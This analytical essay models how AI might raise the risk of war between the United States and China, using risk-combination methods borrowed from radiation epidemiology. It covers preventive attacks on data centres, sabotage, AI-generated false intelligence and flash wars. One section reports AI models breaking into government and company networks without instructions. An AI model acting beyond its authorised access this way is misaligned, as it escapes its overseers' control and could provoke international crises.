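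Committees often combine the absolute and relative models. *The Thoracic Absorption Dose and Secondary Tumor Risk* gives BEIR VII's weights for lung cancer as 70% for the absolute model and 30% for the relative one. *Effective dose in medicine* reports that the International Commission on Radiological Protection uses the same weights for the lung and an even split for most other organs, and that the weights come from committee members' expert opinion. By the time of BEIR VII, researchers had followed the bomb survivors for more than 50 years, but the National Research Council still found it unclear how to allow for the different baselines. Analysts of AI and war have no such data, so they will have to rely even more on judgement.

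Whether we multiply or add can change the estimate a great deal. One Samotsvety forecaster put the chance of a war with over a million deaths at 25% without superintelligence and 60% with it, which raises H from 0.29 to 0.92. With a 15% baseline, multiplying by the ratio gives 40%, adding the difference in H of 0.63 gives 55%, and an even mixture of the two gives about 48%. The estimate varies less, from 36% to 44%, depending on whether we multiply the probability, the annual rate or the odds.

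*Radiation dose rate effects* points out that two groups of people can show different relative risks because their baselines differ, and not only because radiation affected them differently. Similarly, someone who gives an AI factor of 2.2 for war between China and India and 1.5 for war between the United States and China may think that AI adds the same danger to both pairs but that their baselines differ.

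### Attacking a rival to stop its AI

The best candidate for an added term is an attack to stop a rival from developing AI that would give it lasting dominance. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the route to war most relevant to the AGI race. The attacker could be a country that fears falling behind or the leading country protecting its advantage. It might hit chip factories, data centres, power supplies or researchers. A baseline from past wars already includes preventive wars fought for other reasons, but none fought over AI.

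Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks some of the usual reasons to doubt preventive or pre-emptive war are weaker for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up military talks. But AI progress could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a government might feel it had to act before it knew how far its rival had got.

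Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has put numbers on part of this pathway. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, examines the claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will sabotage any rival that races towards superintelligence. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China feels threatened, and estimates three probabilities:

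- 70% that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence;
- 60% that, if so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack;
- 60% that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying the three gives Delaney's estimate of about 25% that sabotage or the threat of it will slow American AI. The same figures imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

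That 17% is not a probability of war. Washington might simply move its AI development to hardened underground sites and carry on. The estimate also has no deadline, and it assumes that the United States gets close enough to superintelligence for the question to arise. Suppose there is a 50% chance of that before 2035, and a 20% chance that an unresolved confrontation kills at least 1,000 people in battle. Then:

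0.5 × 17% × 20% ≈ 1.7%

The 5% in the earlier example looks high, because reaching it would require about a 60% chance that the confrontation becomes a war. But the 1.7% estimate leaves out some routes to war. The two countries could fight before the United States backs down. A failed attack could also provoke retaliation, and Delaney's second probability covers only attacks that cause a long delay. The United States might also be the attacker.

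The main doubt about this pathway is that leaders may not believe in the threat. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than those in the US that language models will lead to superintelligence. There may also be no clear moment to act, because a country can expand its data centres gradually.

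Even a government that believes in the threat may prefer to wait. Mueller suggests that Beijing might let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy their work, and then put it to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

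If disbelief is the main thing preventing an attack, the risk could rise quickly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that leaders ever take the threat seriously, and a 10% chance of war if they do. The chance of war from this cause is then 2%, but it would rise to 10% if a demonstration convinced them. An analyst should therefore revise the added term when leaders start to talk differently about AI, even if nothing has changed over Taiwan.

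Even preventive attack depends partly on how hostile the two countries already are. Britain would be just as far behind the United States in AI as China, but it has no plans to bomb American data centres. Mueller observes that there would be no risk of Chinese preventive attack if Beijing welcomed American leadership in AI. A purely added term would be the same even between close allies, so it is as extreme an assumption as pure multiplication. A mixture of the two is more realistic, as it is for lung cancer.

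### Sabotage that escalates

A government that wants to slow a rival's AI would probably start with something milder than a missile strike. Delaney lists the options from mildest to most severe and thinks the probability falls steeply as severity increases. The mildest is a cyberattack on a data centre or on a model in training. Next come covert sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, and the assassination of leading researchers. The most severe are missile strikes and nuclear detonations, either on the facilities or high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the country.

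Mueller explains that the milder options are hard to deter because an attacker who expects to remain unidentified has little reason to fear punishment. Threatening retaliation in kind may not work either, because a country that is losing the race might accept damage to its own AI programme in exchange for greater damage to the leader's. The victim would then have to threaten something worse than sabotage, which could turn a dispute over data centres into a war. Delaney thinks that China could not launch its long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear.

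Most sabotage will probably stop well short of war. States already hack one another routinely, and a campaign that escalates in small steps gives both sides time to negotiate. The attacks that are easiest to hide also tend to do the least damage. Mueller thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter, because the harm they would do is so obvious, though he warns that a small conflict can grow into a large one.

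Sabotage and preventive attack shouldn't each get a full added term, because Delaney's 17% already covers everything from hacking to nuclear strikes. An analyst who used it for preventive attack and then added a separate figure for sabotage would count many of the same wars twice.

### Intrusions that no government ordered

An AI system might also break into a state's networks without instructions from any government. In September 2026, on the second day of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised for the first time the prospect of hostile acts with no political decision behind them. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks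 during internal tests.

Australia is an American ally, so neither government had much reason to suspect an attack. If an American model broke into a Chinese military network during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing might not believe that the model had acted without orders. Tracing the intrusion to an American model would not show who was responsible, because people in other countries use the same models. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that Anthropic recently caught someone linked to Iran using its Claude models to track American naval forces.

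This pathway seems weaker than preventive attack. Governments have years of practice responding to intrusions without going to war, even intrusions ordered by another government. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. He also sets aside the possibility that AI takes control of weapons on a large scale and starts a war itself, which he considers unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

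The pathway also depends on existing disputes. An unexplained intrusion might lead to a protest and a technical investigation in calm times, but during a crisis it could look like preparation for an attack. If the United States and China had half as many crises, an intrusion would be about half as likely to coincide with one. Most of this risk therefore belongs in m, even though the kind of incident is new.

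### The Chinese ship

The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident that tests the distinction between new and old causes. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler's summary of the story, aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials examined the evidence more closely and stopped the operation.

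The error came from a chatbot that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also had AI write up the result in the military's usual format, which apparently made it look more reliable than it was. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The account comes from four people familiar with the episode, one of whom said it "almost started a war".

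Biddle considers the incident more worrying than the rogue AI scenarios that get most of the attention, because people were supervising the chatbot throughout. That is a fair point about priorities, but the incident involved false intelligence, which is an old cause of war. In 1993, American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection found none. American early-warning systems also produced false alarms every week during the Cold War. AI may have changed how often such errors occur, how convincing they look and how quickly they reach people who can act on them.

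The ship incident therefore belongs in the multiplier. If the United States and China had settled Taiwan and their other disputes, the chatbot could still have made the same mistake, but Washington would probably have called Beijing, and even a mistaken boarding would have been unlikely to lead to fighting.

The same test helps with other pathways, including what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. He compares it to the 2010 stock market "flash crash".

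| Pathway | If the two countries settled their other disputes | Where it mainly belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Attack to stop a rival's AI | Much of the danger could remain | Added term |
| Sabotage of data centres that escalates | The motive could remain, with less risk of escalation | Mostly the added term |
| Intrusion that no government ordered | Intrusions would continue, but few could lead to war | Mostly the multiplier |
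| False intelligence from AI | Errors would continue, but few could lead to war | Multiplier |
| Flash war | Few armed forces would be facing each other | Multiplier |

One near miss is weak evidence about the size of the multiplier. Suppose AI errors led to one extra boarding of a Chinese ship each year, and one boarding in 200 led to war. That would add 0.5 percentage points a year to the baseline's 1.8%, making m about 1.3. If only one boarding in 1,000 led to war, m would be less than 1.06. The person who said that the incident almost started a war presumably thought the chance was much higher, but the United States and China have had worse incidents than a boarding without going to war.

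Anyone making the estimate would also need to know how many false reports human analysts produce without AI, and how many of their mistakes AI catches. Neither figure is public. CNN reported that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and have no common standard for checking the results, so more errors of this kind are likely. The public learned about this error months later from anonymous sources, and there may have been others.

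### Opposite effects within one factor

A multiplier near 1 can mean that AI has little effect on the risk of war, or that it has large effects in opposite directions. Suppose AI makes existing causes 30% less dangerous but creates a new cause with a 5% chance of starting a war:

H = 0.7 × 0.1625 + 0.0513 ≈ 0.165

The chance of war is still about 15%, and the effective factor is 1.02. A programme that removed the new cause and kept the benefits would cut the risk to 11%, but a funder who saw only the factor would conclude that AI was not worth working on.

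Japan and the United States similarly happen to have close overall baseline rates of solid cancers, but only because higher rates of stomach and liver cancer in Japan offset higher rates of breast, colon, lung and prostate cancer in the United States. The National Research Council warns that a combined estimate for all solid cancers may therefore understate the uncertainty about applying Japanese results to Americans.

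Some possible benefits of AI are specific enough to include in a calculation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon suggests that if both sides use AI to hack military systems, neither will be sure its own systems will work, which could make both more reluctant to start a complex operation such as an invasion. He also guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire. But he adds that if China got much better targeting first, it could disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The same technology could therefore raise or lower the factor for a Taiwan war, depending on who gets it first.

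Trust in information is another case. The ship incident happened because people believed an AI system too readily. Frank Bradley, a US special operations leader, worries about the opposite problem. He told a conference in August 2026 that malicious use of simple AI tools was undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). More suspicion might have stopped the ship operation sooner, but in another crisis it could lead a president to ignore a genuine message that the other side was standing down.

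Using a single factor can also exaggerate how much a policy would reduce the risk. In the earlier example, a 15% baseline, an m of 1.2 and a new cause worth 5% together give 22%. Suppose a settlement over Taiwan would remove 80% of the baseline hazard. An analyst with only the effective factor of 1.5 would expect the risk to fall to about 5%. Keeping the two terms separate gives about 9%. More than half of that remaining risk comes from the new cause, fear of a rival's AI, which the settlement would not remove.

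Some measures could reduce one cause of war while increasing another. Brundage wants AI companies to protect their most capable models much better, partly to keep them from terrorists and smaller states. Delaney points out that very strong security would also stop rival governments from seeing a project's progress and make cyberattacks less effective. A frightened government might then turn to missiles sooner. Anyone who wants to preserve options short of missiles might therefore prefer weaker security, despite the thefts it would allow. Building data centres far from towns and military bases seems safer, since sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

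### Objections to adding terms

H_new is a guess, because no past war provides a base rate for attacks on data centres and each step in the calculation from Delaney's figures adds uncertainty. But leaving the term out amounts to guessing that it is zero. The analyst can instead give a range. With a 15% baseline and an m of 1.2, raising the estimate for the new cause from 0.5% to 5% increases the total only from 18% to 22%. Even a tenfold disagreement about it therefore changes the total less than the choice between a factor of 1.2 and one of 2.

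A stronger objection is that listing scenarios inflates the total, because people usually give an event a higher probability when they consider its possible causes one by one. Ten imagined scenarios at 1% each come to almost 10%, and few people would think to give any of them 0.02%. Fear can also grow with attention. AI Frontiers argues that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon, yet worry about AI in nuclear decisions helped move the "Doomsday Clock" of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest it has ever been. After the Cuban missile crisis, the clock stood at 12 minutes to midnight.

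The formula makes this bias worse. A hazard can't be negative, so every new term raises the total, and any way in which AI promotes peace has to enter through m. Someone who spends a week on new causes of war and an hour on m will probably end up with too high an estimate. A better method is to estimate the total for all new causes first, then divide it among the scenarios. If preventive attack then seems to account for the whole 2%, the analyst has to lower the estimates for other scenarios or explain why the first total was wrong.

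The best-supported objection is that AI will mainly amplify old disputes. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang take roughly this view of smaller wars, and several of the arguments for new causes also involve existing ones. Fearon doubts that better prospects for a first strike would lead to a planned attack out of the blue. He worries more that each side will fear the other striking first once they are already in an intense crisis. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen tensions over Taiwan. Delaney thinks that Chinese attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over the island.

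That last possibility should not be in the added term. If China strikes a data centre in the third week of a war over Taiwan, AI has changed how the war goes but has not caused an additional war. H_new should include only wars that would not otherwise have happened, so for most analysts it will be smaller than the list of scenarios suggests.

If the baseline comes from forecasters, it may also already include part of the risk from the new cause, and the analyst should subtract that part instead of dividing by k. For example, if a 15% forecast includes a 2% chance of a preventive attack over AI, the cumulative hazard without it is 0.1625 − 0.0202, or about 0.142, which gives a baseline of 13%. The analyst can then add back their own probability of such an attack. An analyst who agrees with the forecasters will add 2% and return to 15%, while one who thinks leaders will never take superintelligence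 seriously can add nothing.
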